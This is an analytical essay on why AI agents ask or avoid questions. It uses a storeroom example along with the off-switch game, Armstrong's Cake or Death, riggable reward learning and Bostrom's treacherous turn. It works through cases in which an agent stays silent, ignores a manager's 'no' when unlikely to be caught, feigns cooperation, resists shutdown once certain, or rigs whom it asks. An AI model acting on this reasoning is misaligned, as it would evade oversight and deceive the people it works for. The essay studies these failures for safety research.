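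A careful overseer can still be wrong about what they are accepting. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval requests show people a command but not what it will do to their files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

A similar problem arises when people train AI systems by rating their behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses raters who see only part of what happened and so reward whatever looks good given their beliefs. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) builds on this work and explains that worse behaviour can receive the highest rating only if the raters' errors favour it by enough to offset its lower true value.

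Suppose the storeroom manager wants to keep the stock and the tax records but wrongly believes that these boxes are empty. To keep the earlier numbers, suppose also that 2 in 7 managers believe this, regardless of what they meant by the order, and that a manager who meant to keep the contents would let the boxes go only because of this belief.

When the manager says "I wouldn't object", the floor-space agent has all it needs. The manager's reasons for accepting don't matter to the agent as long as nobody looks inside the boxes.

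For the agent scored on meaning, the manager's acceptance is like the burglar alarm because it depends on both what the manager meant and what the manager believes. After hearing "I wouldn't object", this agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the manager meant to keep the contents. If it then learns that the manager thinks the boxes are empty, that belief explains the lack of an objection, so the probability returns to 70% and the agent would use the garage after all. This agent therefore has a reason to ask, "Do you know the tax records are in here?", even though the floor-space agent has stopped asking.

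Before either agent knows what will be accepted, the position is reversed. Finding out whether the manager thinks the boxes are empty is worth about 11 square metres to the floor-space agent, because it helps predict an objection, but nothing to the other agent, because the answer alone doesn't help it work out what the manager meant. An AI may therefore ask what you believe in order to predict whether you will object, without being concerned that you might be mistaken.

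### When the floor-space agent would ask what was meant

The calculations so far assume that the manager can accurately say how they would react. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that information can be valuable to an agent that has no way of getting it. A pilot would benefit from knowing the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. The storeroom agent would benefit from knowing whether the manager will accept disposal, but asking gets it only the manager's forecast. People may well know what they meant better than they know how they will react to a skip full of boxes.

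Suppose the manager's forecast is right with probability q, whatever the forecast is. Asking about acceptance is then worth 45q − 25 square metres, provided that q is high enough for the floor-space agent to act on the reply. This is 20 square metres when q is 1. When q is below about 82%, it is less than 12, and the agent would do better to ask what the manager meant. If the forecast is unreliable, knowing what the manager meant can still help the agent clear more floor, so it might want to ask both questions.

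The manager might also let the boxes go today and regret it next week. Suppose a manager who meant to keep them always finds out eventually, and then switches the robots off for long enough to lose the agent another 50 square metres. The manager's original intention then affects the agent's payoff even if the manager accepts the boxes' removal on the day.

If this agent asks only about acceptance and hears "I wouldn't object", it can expect to clear 80 square metres by throwing the boxes out, because there is a 40% chance that it will later lose 50 of its 100. The average of this and the 60 it gets after an objection is 70, so the question is worth 10. "What did you mean?" is still worth 12, so it is now the better question even for an agent that cares only about floor space.

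The ranking changes when the later loss is more than 40 square metres, because a disposal that the manager comes to regret then leaves the agent with less space than using the garage would. If the loss is smaller, learning what was meant still adds nothing once the agent knows what will be accepted, even though a later loss is possible. The threshold applies to the expected loss, so if the manager had only a 10% chance of finding out, the loss would have to be more than 400 square metres.

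A better question about acceptance would be, "Will you object to this now or at any time later?" If the manager could answer it reliably, the agent would again have no need to know what the manager meant. But people often approve of things they later regret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. In a small number, people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then expressed regret with comments such as "it wasn't me". In separate feedback data, users gave above-average approval to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, judgements or actions.

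*RLHS* (2025) reports that an AI adviser served people better when the evaluators in its training had seen simulated consequences of its advice than when they rated the advice immediately. So approval in hindsight can differ enough from immediate approval to change what an AI learns to do. It can also differ from what the person originally meant. A manager who meant to keep the boxes, for example, might later be glad they are gone.

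The possibility of regret makes it harder to tell the two agents apart. An AI that expects to work for the same people for years has a lot to lose if they come to regret what it did, so it may ask what they meant even if it cares only about floor space. But people will regret what it did only if they realize that something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that most people who had acted on false beliefs encouraged by an AI went on believing them. If the manager will probably never look for the tax records, the expected loss is small, and the floor-space agent goes back to asking only whether the manager would object.

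## Asking for effect, staying silent and ignoring the answer

The calculations so far assumed that asking a question only gets the agent an answer. But people also react to being asked. A manager who hears "May I throw the boxes out?" may look inside them, start watching the robots, or relax because the agent seems careful. Any of these reactions can change how much floor the agent clears, whatever the manager answers.

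Good's theorem doesn't cover such questions, because it assumes that learning doesn't change the agent's options or their payoffs. Neth points out that a proposal alone could break this assumption. For example, when the robot Rob suggests an expensive hotel to Alice, the suggestion might change what she wants. Neth sets this possibility aside, but he worries that an AI could have an incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

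An agent with a fixed objective therefore has to consider how the manager will react to a question as well as what it will learn from the answer. Because of the reaction it expects, the agent may avoid an informative question or ask one whose answer it already knows.

### Information that other people react to

Someone who wants health insurance may have good reason to refuse a free genetic test if insurers will know about it. An insurer might suspect that people who have taken the test and want a generous policy have had bad news, and charge them all more. The harm comes from the insurer knowing that the customer has the result, not from the result itself.

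Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, show by example that a piece of information can help both players in a game, only the player who receives it, or only the player who doesn't, and that it can also harm both. The exception is zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and only if the players share the same beliefs. They conclude that the effect of information depends on what the players know about each other's knowledge.

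Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that the usual demonstrations compare two different games. He argues that if we treat both situations as parts of one larger game, a player who alone gets better information can't be worse off at equilibrium. The insurance example fits this, since a test that no insurer could suspect would leave the customer no worse off.

People seem to grasp the point without any theory. Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, showed pairs of participants two games and let each choose whether to learn, for free, which one they were about to play. The other player heard about this choice before the game began. Participants recognized that giving up the information could lead the other player to cooperate more, and their tendency to give it up matched the theory's prediction for rational players.

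The manager knows whenever the storeroom agent asks a question, and may react to it. Reading the manager's old emails gave the agent most of the same information without causing a reaction.

### When silence pays better than asking

Suppose the manager no longer sees everything the robots do. If the robots start throwing boxes out unannounced, the manager notices in time with probability q. As before, a manager who notices has a 50% chance of objecting and stopping the robots after they have cleared 10 square metres instead of 100. Silent disposal therefore has an expected value of 100 − 45q.

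Suppose also that asking makes the manager watch. If the answer is no, the manager will be there to stop any disposal, so the agent uses the garage. Asking is then worth 80 square metres, as it was when the manager saw everything.

| Chance that the manager notices | Discard silently | Ask, then choose | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 80 | Stays silent |
| 20% | 91 | 80 | Stays silent |
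| 44% (4/9) | 80 | 80 | Either |
| 60% | 73 | 80 | Asks |
| 100% | 55 | 80 | Asks |

The agent asks only if q is greater than 4/9. If q is 20%, staying silent scores 91 and asking scores 80, so the agent stays silent. In 40% of cases, it will then throw out boxes that the manager would have objected to losing, without the manager noticing in time.

The agent has the same beliefs about the manager's wishes in every row of the table. Only how likely the manager is to notice changes, so oversight, rather than concern for the manager, leads the agent to ask.

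A manager who can't watch the agent more closely could still get it to ask by raising the penalty for being caught. If an agent that the manager has to stop also faced the earlier penalty of another 1,000 square metres, the threshold would fall from 44% to just under 4%. This works only if the agent believes the penalty will be applied and the penalty reduces something its objective counts.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses a simulation to show that an AI can learn to ask even when the answer can't tell it what anyone meant. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can override the AI only if it asks. The AI's original route ran through lava. The simulated human knew nothing about the goal of the task, and when it stepped in, it picked a random move that avoided the lava. The AI still learned to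 ask as it approached the lava, and asking kept it out.

An agent may also stay silent because it expects a question to change too little. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that shares its operator's goals. The robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed, which is worth 430 if the rack is sound and −840 if it isn't. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, which gives the plan an expected value of 49.

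She would therefore let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would achieve nothing, so the robot makes the dangerous grab without asking. If both understood that the robot asks only when something is wrong, she would stop it when it asked. With Tong's numbers, this understanding would be worth 96 on average compared with never asking.

So an overseer can't infer from silence alone that an agent has different goals. Tong's robot stays silent because the operator wouldn't take the question as a warning, whereas the storeroom agent stays silent because the manager would pay attention.

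### Ignoring the answer

Suppose instead that asking the question doesn't make the manager more watchful. The agent asks whether it may throw the boxes out, and the manager says no and goes back to work.

The agent now knows that the manager will stop the robots if they are caught. The chance of being caught is still q, so disposal is worth 100 − 90q, compared with 60 for the garage. If q is below 4/9, the agent throws the boxes out anyway. When q is 20%, it expects to clear 82 square metres by ignoring the manager and 60 by obeying.

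This is the same threshold as before, because asking and obeying leads to a different action from staying silent only if the manager would say no. In that case, the agent that asks uses the garage, while the silent agent throws the boxes out. So an agent that would rather stay silent than ask a manager who will then watch would also ignore the answer of a manager who won't watch.

Below the threshold, then, the answer has no value to the agent, so the agent won't give up even a minute to hear it. A "no" would settle what the manager will accept, raising the agent's estimate of the chance that the manager objects from 50% to 100%, but it wouldn't make intervention likely enough to change the agent's plan.

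A question will often make the manager a little more watchful without making discovery certain. Suppose it raises the chance of noticing from 20% to 30%. After a "no", disposal is still worth 73, so the agent would ignore the answer, and asking has an expected value of 86.5, compared with 91 for silence. Extra attention reduces the agent's expected floor space whenever the chance of noticing starts below 4/9, but makes no difference above that, because the agent would obey a "no" anyway.

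People who are asked for permission usually assume their answer will count. An agent like this one would take it into account only if they were likely enough to notice being ignored.

### Asking for effect

Suppose again that the manager sees everything, but that people are more agreeable when consulted, so asking raises the chance that the manager will accept disposal from 50% to 70%. Asking is then worth 88 square metres (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60), 28 more than the 60 the agent could get from the garage without asking.

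Only 20 of those 28 square metres come from information. The agent would gain that much if it could find out what the manager thought without the manager knowing. The other 8 come from influence, because some managers who would have objected to the disposal now agree to it.

A question's value can also come entirely from its influence on the person asked. Some managers don't mind what happens to the boxes as long as someone consults them first. If the agent is sure it has such a manager, it knows the answer will be yes. It still gains 40 square metres by asking, because the manager would stop a disposal that nobody had mentioned.

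To separate the two parts, we can compare asking with learning the manager's view in secret:

| Situation | Best without asking | Learn in secret | Ask | Gain from information | Gain from the manager's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager notices 20% of the time, but watches if asked | 91 | 91 | 80 | 0 | −11 |
| Manager notices 60% of the time, but watches if asked | 73 | 80 | 80 | 7 | 0 |
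| Manager sees everything and is more agreeable if asked | 60 | 80 | 88 | 20 | 8 |
| Manager sees everything and objects only if not asked | 60 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 40 |

Good's theorem guarantees that the gain from information is never negative, but it doesn't cover the gain from the manager's reaction. The agent learns nothing from the most valuable question in the table. An agent that expects its questions to influence people therefore has some reason to prefer the question most likely to get a yes, even if it would learn more from another.

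An agent scored on what the manager meant has no such reason. What the manager meant was fixed when they gave the order, and a friendlier answer now doesn't change it. In the earlier example, there was a 30% chance that the manager meant to get rid of the boxes, and every manager who meant that would already allow disposal. So if being asked raises acceptance from 50% to 70%, the extra permission must come entirely from managers who meant to keep the boxes.

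After hearing "I wouldn't object", the agent scored on meaning would then see only a 43% chance, down from 60%, that the manager meant to get rid of the boxes. It would use the garage whatever the answer, so the question's value to it would fall from 0.1 to zero. The same friendliness makes the question more valuable to the floor-space agent.

Asking for effect can be benign. In a repeated version of Tong's model, the operator takes each question into account only from the next round onwards. The robot may ask in order to warn her about the next retrieval, even though it knows she will let this one go ahead. Asking has an immediate downside and the benefit comes later, so the robot needs to be slightly more confident that she is the kind of operator who would want to stop a hazard.

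A question can also affect how far the manager trusts the agent with other work. When the manager notices only 20% of disposals but would watch if asked, the agent clears 11 square metres less by asking. Asking is still worthwhile if it makes the manager more than 11 percentage points more likely to hand over another room where the agent would clear 100 square metres. The manager would presumably withdraw this trust if the agent ignored the answer, so the agent would also obey a "no". It would look just like an agent that cared what the manager wanted, but only while the manager had more rooms to hand over.

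This is a small version of what Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, calls the treacherous turn. A weak AI cooperates, and does so more convincingly as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it starts pursuing its own goals directly.

In one of his examples, an AI has the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first, it can only do this in roughly the intended way, by giving helpful answers and making money. Later, it works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the same goal more reliably. If other people could still stop it, it might keep this idea to itself for a while.

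Bostrom's example is a thought experiment, so we can't use it to estimate how likely such behaviour is. It does show that weak agents with very different goals can all behave well. They can also all make a habit of asking questions, which is a fairly easy way to seem cooperative.

### Hearing an answer and deferring to it

The agents so far were free to follow or ignore the manager's answer. *Deferring* means committing to do what the answer says.

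Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game models deferring to a human. The robot can act at once, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. The action is worth U if it goes ahead, and being off is worth 0. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, stress that the game can represent any situation in which an agent may hand a decision to a human. The "off" option could, for example, be moving boxes to the garage.

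The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better of its other two options:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action worth U go ahead. In the original game, U is the action's value to the human, but for a fixed-objective agent we can read it as the agent's own score.

If the human's choice doesn't depend on U, then π(U) is a constant p, and waiting is worth p · E[U]. That lies between 0, the value of stopping, and E[U], the value of acting, so waiting never beats the better of the two. As the same paper puts it, being switched off by a person then gives the agent no more information than being struck by lightning.

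The storeroom agent is in this position when the manager is away for the week and can answer the phone but can't stop the robots. Throwing the boxes out clears 100 square metres, whatever the manager says and however strongly the manager feels about it. If the agent committed to obeying the manager, it would expect to clear only 80, because half the time it would have to use the garage.

A manager who is in the building may stop the robots after saying no, so the answer can be relevant to how much floor space the agent clears. The agent then does better by deferring than by discarding silently if q is above 4/9. But unless asking makes the manager more watchful, the agent does at least as well by hearing the answer without promising to follow it. When q is 20%, it expects to clear 91 square metres if it is free to ignore the manager and 80 if it isn't. It would make that promise only if doing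 so brought it something else, such as the manager's trust.

### An agent that serves the human

For an agent built to satisfy the human's preferences, by contrast, U is the action's value to the human. A rational human who knows U will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so the human's choice depends on exactly what the agent is trying to maximize. This agent therefore never loses by waiting for the human's decision, and it gains if it thinks U could be either positive or negative.

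Neth shows that a small chance of a misleading answer can remove this advantage. When Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, deferring to her has an expected value of 40.5, compared with 40 for booking outright. Her answer might be misleading because Rob mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. If this happens more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

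If ε is the probability of a misleading answer, deferring is worth 0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5, or 40.5 − 41ε. Rob gives up a hotel worth 45 on average whenever Alice wrongly says no, while deferring saves her only 5 on average when she really dislikes it. A very small error rate therefore cancels the benefit.

Neth stresses that deferring differs from learning. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then decide for himself, hearing it would do no harm. But at an error rate of 2%, he would book the hotel even after a "no", because he would think it too likely that she had misspoken. So Rob can end up ignoring the answer, as the storeroom agent does, although he believes he is doing it for Alice's sake.

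An agent is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a less obvious case, in which an assistant has code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, but only the human knows which system is running. The wrong code merely fails on the new system, for a penalty of 1, but crashes the computer on the old system, for a penalty of 5.

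If the assistant always waits for approval, a human with the old system will refuse, because she can't tell whether the code would crash it. The average payoff is then 1. If the assistant runs the older, safer code without asking and waits only with the newer code, the average payoff is 1.75. Telling her which code it has would be better, but the assistant can't do that in this model.

Neth replies that in cases like these, safety depends on the agent's initial beliefs. Rob's confidence may be reasonable when he books a hotel, but he might be just as confident about a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange. He was made uncertain because people can't write down exactly what they want, and Neth thinks giving him the right initial beliefs is presumably just as hard.

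### When there is nothing left to learn

An AI that defers because it is uncertain also tends to stop deferring once it is certain. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that already observes everything the human observes never needs to defer, even if neither of them knows the whole situation. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a human who sometimes misjudges her options, and find that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

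AI safety researchers use *fully updated deference* to refer to the problem that an AI has no further reason to defer to people once it has learned all it can about its ideal goal. While it is still unsure, it can take an attempt to shut it down as evidence that it has been pursuing the wrong goal, which gives it a reason to allow the shutdown. But if it can foresee that it will later stop deferring, it may already have a reason to avoid shutdown, which would end its learning and its chance to act on what it learned.

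Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their model assumes that the human's decision about the off switch is the robot's only source of information about its objective. They say that if other sources are available, the robot may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* adds that the original game lasts only one round, so the robot loses no chance to learn or act later if it is switched off.

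An AI that believes it can never learn the right goal by watching people has no reason to treat their attempt to shut it down as evidence about that goal. Giving an AI this belief is therefore a poor way to preserve deference.

Defenders of the approach can reply that an AI that has correctly learned what people want will serve them better by carrying on, so trying to stop it would be a mistake by their own standards. This seems right, but it assumes that the AI's initial beliefs gave enough probability to what people actually want. If they didn't, the AI could study people indefinitely and still become confident in the wrong goal. It would then see no reason to defer when people most needed it to.

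Another approach is to make deference part of the objective, so that it doesn't depend on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes an agent with five measures of success, including deference, truthfulness and task reward, weighted so that the more important ones always come first. If a storeroom agent of this kind put obeying the manager ahead of floor space, it would obey a "no" even if the manager had no way of checking.

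Whether the AI would ask depends on what its builders reward. If they reward only obedience to the answers it receives, it can clear the whole floor without ever asking and still get a perfect score.

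## Questions whose answers would change the agent's goal

An agent with a fixed objective can hear the manager say no and carry on anyway, because the answer changes only its beliefs. Designers could try to prevent this by building a *value-learning agent*, whose goal changes with people's answers. If the manager said that the tax records matter, the agent would then count keeping them as success. One might expect such an agent to ask questions constantly, since that is how it finds out what to pursue.

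But the agent already has a goal, perhaps only a provisional one, when it decides whether to ask, and it may be able to guess how the answer would change that goal. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that the agent may therefore avoid the question or word it to get a different answer. His main example is a dilemma called "Cake or Death", named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard.

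### Cake or Death

The agent is unsure which of two value systems is correct and thinks they are equally likely. One gives it a point for every cake it bakes, and the other gives it a point for every death it causes. It can produce either one cake or three deaths. Before choosing, it can ask its programmer, without penalty, which is better. The programmer's answer will make the agent certain which system is correct.

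If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths. There is a 50% chance that deaths are what count, so causing three has an expected score of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for making a cake.

In what Armstrong calls the naive version, the agent uses its present, evenly divided values to calculate the value of asking. Half the time, the programmer will say "cake" and the agent will bake one, which is worth 0.5. The other half of the time, the programmer will say "death" and the agent will cause three deaths, which are worth 1.5. The average is 1, which is less than the 1.5 the agent would get by causing three deaths without asking, so it decides not to ask.

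The agent mistakenly uses its current values to judge what a later self with different values will do. After hearing "cake", it would count a cake as 1 point, and after hearing "death", it would count three deaths as 3 points. If it uses the values it will have at the time, asking is worth 2 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3), as Armstrong's earlier forum post *Cake, or death!* works out. This is more than 1.5, so the agent asks.

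The correct rule is to choose the action *a* that maximizes

Σ_w P(w | e, a) · Σ_u u(w) · P(C(u) | w)

Here w is a way the world might turn out, including anything the programmer says, and e is the agent's evidence so far. Each u is a value system that might be correct, and u(w) is that world's score under u. P(C(u) | w) is the probability that u is the correct one in that world. The naive agent replaces this last term with P(C(u) | e, a), the probability when the agent chooses its action. That probability is 0.5 for both value systems, whatever the programmer says later. Armstrong warns that designers could easily make this error without noticing.

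### When the agent knows what it would hear

An agent that avoids this error can still have a reason not to ask. Suppose it has watched the programmer long enough to know that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cakes and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly divided, and three deaths score 1.5. So it causes the three deaths without asking.

Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability. A child does something similar when they take another biscuit without asking because they know a parent would forbid it.

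The same agent would have a strong incentive to ask if it expected an answer that would raise its score. If it could make three cakes or cause only one death, hearing "cake" would raise its expected score from 1.5 to 3, so it would give up almost 1.5 points to get the programmer to say "cake".

| What the agent can make | What it expects to hear | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cake or three deaths | Either answer (naive version) | 1 | 1.5 |
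| One cake or three deaths | Either answer (error corrected) | 2 | 1.5 |
| One cake or three deaths | "Cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
| Three cakes or one death | "Cake" | 3 | 1.5 |

A commenter on *Cake, or death!* was puzzled that an agent could know the programmer would say "cake" without already knowing that cakes are right. This is possible in Armstrong's example because what makes cakes right for this agent is the programmer actually saying so. The commenter replied that the problem seems to go away if a "world" includes what *would* happen under each action the agent might take, so that the programmer's answer is a fact even if nobody asks.

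Armstrong's own remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". No action may change the probability that the agent expects to end up giving to any value system:

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

Ordinary beliefs follow a similar rule, as the storeroom agent's did when it read the manager's emails. Under Armstrong's condition, an agent that foresees the answer "cake" must already believe that cakes are right. It then gives three deaths no value and bakes a cake whether or not it asks. An agent can still learn from an answer it can't foresee. Such an answer might move its probability for cakes from 50% to 0% or 100%, which the condition allows because the two possibilities average 50%.

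Armstrong notes that an agent that meets the condition looks for information about its values only to make better decisions.

### Statements that mix facts and values

The condition has a loophole. Suppose the agent knows that it can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will learn whether cakes or deaths are the easy option before it has to choose. It plans to make three of whichever is easy, which has an expected score of 1.5.

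Now suppose the agent expects a reliable source to answer its question with "The right thing is the hard one." Once it learned which option was hard, it would know that option was right, make one of it, and score 1. It would therefore prefer not to ask. If it instead expected to hear that the right thing was the easy one, it would score 3 by asking and would strongly prefer to ask.

Armstrong's condition doesn't rule this out. The statement treats cakes and deaths alike, so the agent's probability for each value system stays at 50% whether or not it hears the statement. But hearing it changes how the agent thinks values relate to facts. Its probability that cakes are right if they turn out to be easy falls from 50% to zero.

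He therefore strengthens the condition so that it holds given any fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

An agent that expects to hear "the hard one" must already believe that whichever of cakes and deaths is easier to make is the wrong one. It will make the harder one even if it avoids the conversation, so it gains nothing by avoiding it. An ordinary agent is in the same position with any bad news, because the news is just as true if the agent doesn't listen.

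Armstrong admits that he doesn't know how to build such an agent and that the stronger condition may be too strict to be useful. He also considers giving an agent an extra desire to find out its values, which might make sense early on, when it has the most to learn. But the agent would then again have a reason to avoid some conversations, namely those with people whose contrary opinions would make it less sure of what it had learned.

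### An agent that is indifferent to the answer

Armstrong's alternative is an "indifferent" agent, which receives compensation whenever its values change. Suppose an agent values only deaths and expects to score 3 if it keeps valuing them. The programmer may switch it to valuing only cakes, from which it expects to score 1. When the switch happens, the agent's score drops by the 1 point it expects from cakes and rises by the 3 points it would have expected from deaths. It therefore expects 3 points with or without the switch.

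If u stands for the old values and v for the new ones, the agent's score after the switch is

v − E[v | switch] + E[u | no switch]

After the switch, the two added terms are constants, so they don't affect what the agent does next, and it bakes. Before the switch, it behaves as if its current values will last forever. To define "no switch", Armstrong sends the signal through a random process that almost always transmits it but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently.

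This agent has no reason to ask the question, though it doesn't avoid it. It wouldn't ask if asking took a minute that it could use to pursue its current goal. It might not protect the mechanism by which people change its values, and it might build other agents that lack the mechanism. It would also sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain by its present values. Designers could add a preference for learning, which would upset the balance between the terms, although Armstrong thinks they could at least calculate by how much.

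### Choosing whom to ask

An agent that can't predictably change its values by choosing whether to ask might still be able to do so by choosing whom to ask. In one variant of Cake or Death, the world contains 100 Happy Harrys, who always answer "cake", and one Gory Gertrude, who always answers "death".

Suppose again that the agent can make one cake or cause three deaths, and that whoever it asks will determine its values by answering. Asking Harry is worth 1, asking nobody is worth 1.5, and asking Gertrude is worth 3. The agent therefore asks Gertrude and will sincerely act on her answer.

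Its designers might try to stop this by making it ask a person chosen at random. The question would then be worth only about 1.02, because the answer would almost certainly be "cake", and the agent would prefer not to ask. But in this variant the agent also incubates the next generation of 1,000 people before it asks, and it can decide how many will be Harrys and how many Gertrudes. If it makes them all Gertrudes, asking a random person is worth about 2.8, so the agent would ask.

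Armstrong suggests subtler ways of getting a preferred answer. An agent could ask people when they are tired, use ambiguous words, or choose hypothetical cases that favor that answer. For example, many people react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person than to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally quite similar. An agent that has to generalize from a few examples could ask about whichever case would lead it to the values it wanted. An indifferent agent would have no reason to prefer one answer, and would probably just ask whoever was nearest.

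### Learning processes that an agent can influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) generalizes these problems. In its example, a child is choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor, and will adopt whichever goal a parent recommends. Succeeding as a banker is easier and worth 10, while succeeding as a doctor is worth 1.

They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change which goal it expects to end up with, on average. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control. For example, the child might know that both parents will give the same answer, but not what it is. Asking either parent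 then reveals the answer without affecting it.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. For example, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide whether it plays white and wants white to win, or plays black and wants black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the sides, so that it will want its opponent to win. The agent will make the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning it. This changes which goal goes with which side, but each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable.

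With a riggable process, an agent may do something that is worse for every goal it might adopt. Suppose there is a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career the child adopts. The child still asks her, because being a banker with the penalty scores 9 and being a doctor without it scores 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to this kind of waste under some relabelling of the goals.

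They also trained simple agents on a small grid. Money lay one step to the north and a stethoscope one step to the south, the father stood one step to the west, and the mother stood two steps to the east. Each step lost the agent 0.1. Until it asked somebody, the standard agent gave equal weight to both careers. The researchers compared it with a "counterfactual" agent, for which the right career was whatever the mother would say if asked. The last two columns of this table score both agents by the mother's answer:

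| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own measure | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
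| Both will say the same, but it doesn't know what | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the standard agent knows that the mother will say "banker", it still walks over to ask her. It learns nothing, but banking becomes its goal only if it hears her say so. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them and collects the money, and it can still count half of the money's value.

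Each agent knows exactly what answer it would get, but an observer could easily mistake the one that checks with its mother for a careful agent and the one that asks nobody for an agent with no doubts. Armstrong and colleagues also mention an algorithm that is indirectly rewarded when a user enters a secret password correctly, which gives it a reason to tell the user the password while nominally asking for it.

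The counterfactual approach can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The researchers explain it with instructions about an envelope. An agent told to pursue the goal that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago can only find out what that goal is, whereas one told to pursue the goal that will be there in an hour can write its own. But if the instruction is to pursue the goal that *would have been* in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, writing a new message doesn't help, because the message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

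This solution requires designers to get a lot right beforehand, including the definitions of "parent" and "asking". The researchers also warn that if people can modify the learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who expect to make mistakes would probably want to keep the ability to modify it.

### Which of these problems a fixed objective shares

The naive agent's reasoning is a mistake only because its designers wanted it to learn, and would be correct for an agent with a fixed objective. The storeroom agent judges everything by floor space, so if the manager could give it a new goal by answering its question, it would judge that goal by how much floor space it would lose. While the manager is away, an answer that made the agent *want* to obey would lose it 20 square metres on average, just as a promise to obey would.

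The agent's reason to avoid a question whose answer it foresees doesn't carry over as directly here, because that reason depends on a measure of success that gives weight to what people say. The storeroom agent's measure is floor space, so it can't make its task easier by getting the manager to endorse an easier goal. It may still want a particular answer, but only because of what the manager will then do.

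Some fixed objectives, however, refer to what people say. Armstrong and colleagues point out that their value-learning agent can also be described as maximizing a single score that depends on its whole history, including the answers it hears. An agent with the fixed objective "do whatever the manager says when asked" would therefore have a reason to seek easy instructions.

An objective that refers to what the manager meant when giving the order avoids this problem, because that meaning is already settled. The indifferent agent's compensation has no role in a strictly fixed objective, because the goal never changes.

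### Would the AI check before changing the programmers?

The dispute about Loosemore's checking code is over whether the AI must consult people or merely tries to score well on consulting them. Loosemore quotes a passage from Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) about an AI whose preferences include maximizing the programmers' satisfaction with its code. Yudkowsky argues that the AI might satisfy this preference more fully by rewiring the programmers' brains than by any change to the code.

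Loosemore finds it odd that an AI that is supposed to check with the programmers before it acts would rewire their brains before asking whether it could. He takes Yudkowsky to be suggesting that ignoring the check would be more efficient. In the longer essay, Loosemore calls this a bait-and-switch, because it lets the AI override its checking code for efficiency but not override its motivation code when the programmers say that the motivation code contains a mistake. He proposes ranking efficiency well below the duty to check.

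Yudkowsky and Loosemore are describing different designs. Yudkowsky's AI has its programmers' satisfaction as a term in the objective it maximizes, while Loosemore's AI has a rule about which actions it may take. Suppose a manager would be 8 out of 10 satisfied with a well-cleared storeroom, but 10 out of 10 satisfied with anything if the AI altered her brain. An AI that maximizes satisfaction prefers the altered manager. Giving efficiency a lower priority wouldn't help, because the altered manager would still be more satisfied.

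Yudkowsky's *User maximization* gives the general version. If an AI's task is to maximize the probability that it carries out the user's instructions, and the instructions are a variable in that formula, then its designers have told it to try to get easier instructions. His *User manipulation* adds that this is only the default, so designers might be able to prevent it.

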